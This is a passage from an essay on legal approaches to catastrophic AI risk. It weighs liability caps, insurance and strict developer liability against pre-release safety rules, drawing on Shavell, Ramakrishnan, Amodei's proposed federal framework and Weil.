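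Trout wants the cap to be higher than the company's resources but low enough to insure. That argument was stronger in 2024, when a cap of $200 billion was above the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, though not of Google or Meta. Now a cap would have to exceed $1.5 trillion to be more than Anthropic's owners could lose. No insurer could cover that, so no cap can meet both conditions for the largest developers.

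Trout also argues that a much higher cap wouldn't produce more care, because once a company has bought the safety measures that work, extra liability only discourages it from developing models. Ramakrishnan's figures give this some support, since no company in that example buys more safety once it has over $37.5 billion at stake. But society may be better off with less development if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Trout's other reason is that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but this justifies limiting only the insurance policy, not the company's liability. A law could require a developer to buy $200 billion of cover, if insurers would sell it, and still make it pay for the rest of the harm out of its own resources.

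Making only the developer liable would simplify lawsuits and prevent insurers from having to pay several times for one accident. But a cloud company that had helped push through a reckless release would owe nothing, even though under current law it might be the only defendant with enough money to pay.

### Rules that apply before release

Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. A regulator can order a precaution before anyone is hurt. To deter a company from disobeying, the penalty only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule, divided by the chance of getting caught, rather than match the harm a disaster would cause.

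In Ramakrishnan's example, the $5 billion company saves $145 million by choosing the $10 million regime over the $200 million one, after accounting for its own greater risk of ruin. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over $290 million makes the cheaper regime a worse choice for the company. The company could pay that fine, although it could not pay for a $200 billion disaster. The new state laws set maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million per violation, far below the fine needed. A regulator that can block the release doesn't need to rely on fines.

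Shavell saw a role for liability alongside rules, because a regulator usually knows less than a company about how dangerous that company's work is and so tends to set one standard for everybody. Liability gives a company with an unusually dangerous project a reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a regulator requires every developer in Ramakrishnan's example to buy the $50 million regime. The $5 billion company has to buy it instead of the $10 million regime it would have chosen, while a strictly liable company with $100 billion still buys the $200 million one. Shavell found that the standard should be lower when rules and liability work together than when the regulator relies on rules alone.

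Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation as AI has become more dangerous. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that detailed rules might be premature and that the country should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and rules that apply before release were urgently needed. Besides harms that would bankrupt a developer, he worries that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers. This is especially serious in AI because most of the people who could discover those dangers work for the developers.

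Ramakrishnan also suggests ways of using liability to encourage investigation. If a developer caused a catastrophe without having hired competent independent investigators, its directors and officers could have to pay personally. They could also have to pay if the developer had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer already used and that would probably have prevented the disaster. These rules would give executives a clear way to protect themselves, without requiring legislators to understand the technology. But he doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to study and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

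Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation is a current version of this approach. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast models can help build better models, and slower development overall. It would give the government power to block risky training. In June, he had already called for compulsory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

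None of the five parts concerns compensation, so victims would still bear the uncovered loss if a disaster happened. But an order to stop a training run works however little money the company has, and it can prevent a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue. Limits on speed also help when regulators don't yet know which precautions work, because the limits give researchers time to find out.

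Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Congress may be more receptive after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House could resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic so far as chilly.

Even if Congress passes such a law, its effect will depend on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore mean little unless CAISI had enough staff and equipment to evaluate every new frontier model in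 time.

Rules also fail when regulators don't know what to require. Weil doubts that anyone yet knows how to make an advanced system safe, and expects Congress to require some useless precautions and miss some valuable ones. A developer that has followed all the rules may still know of a danger they overlook. Liability gives it a reason to deal with that danger, or to wait until it can, provided it has enough to lose. Weil wants any new statute to say that it doesn't displace injury claims. Under the framework with the deadline, for example, a developer could lawfully release a model because the evaluators had run out of time, but it could still be sued for the harm the model did.
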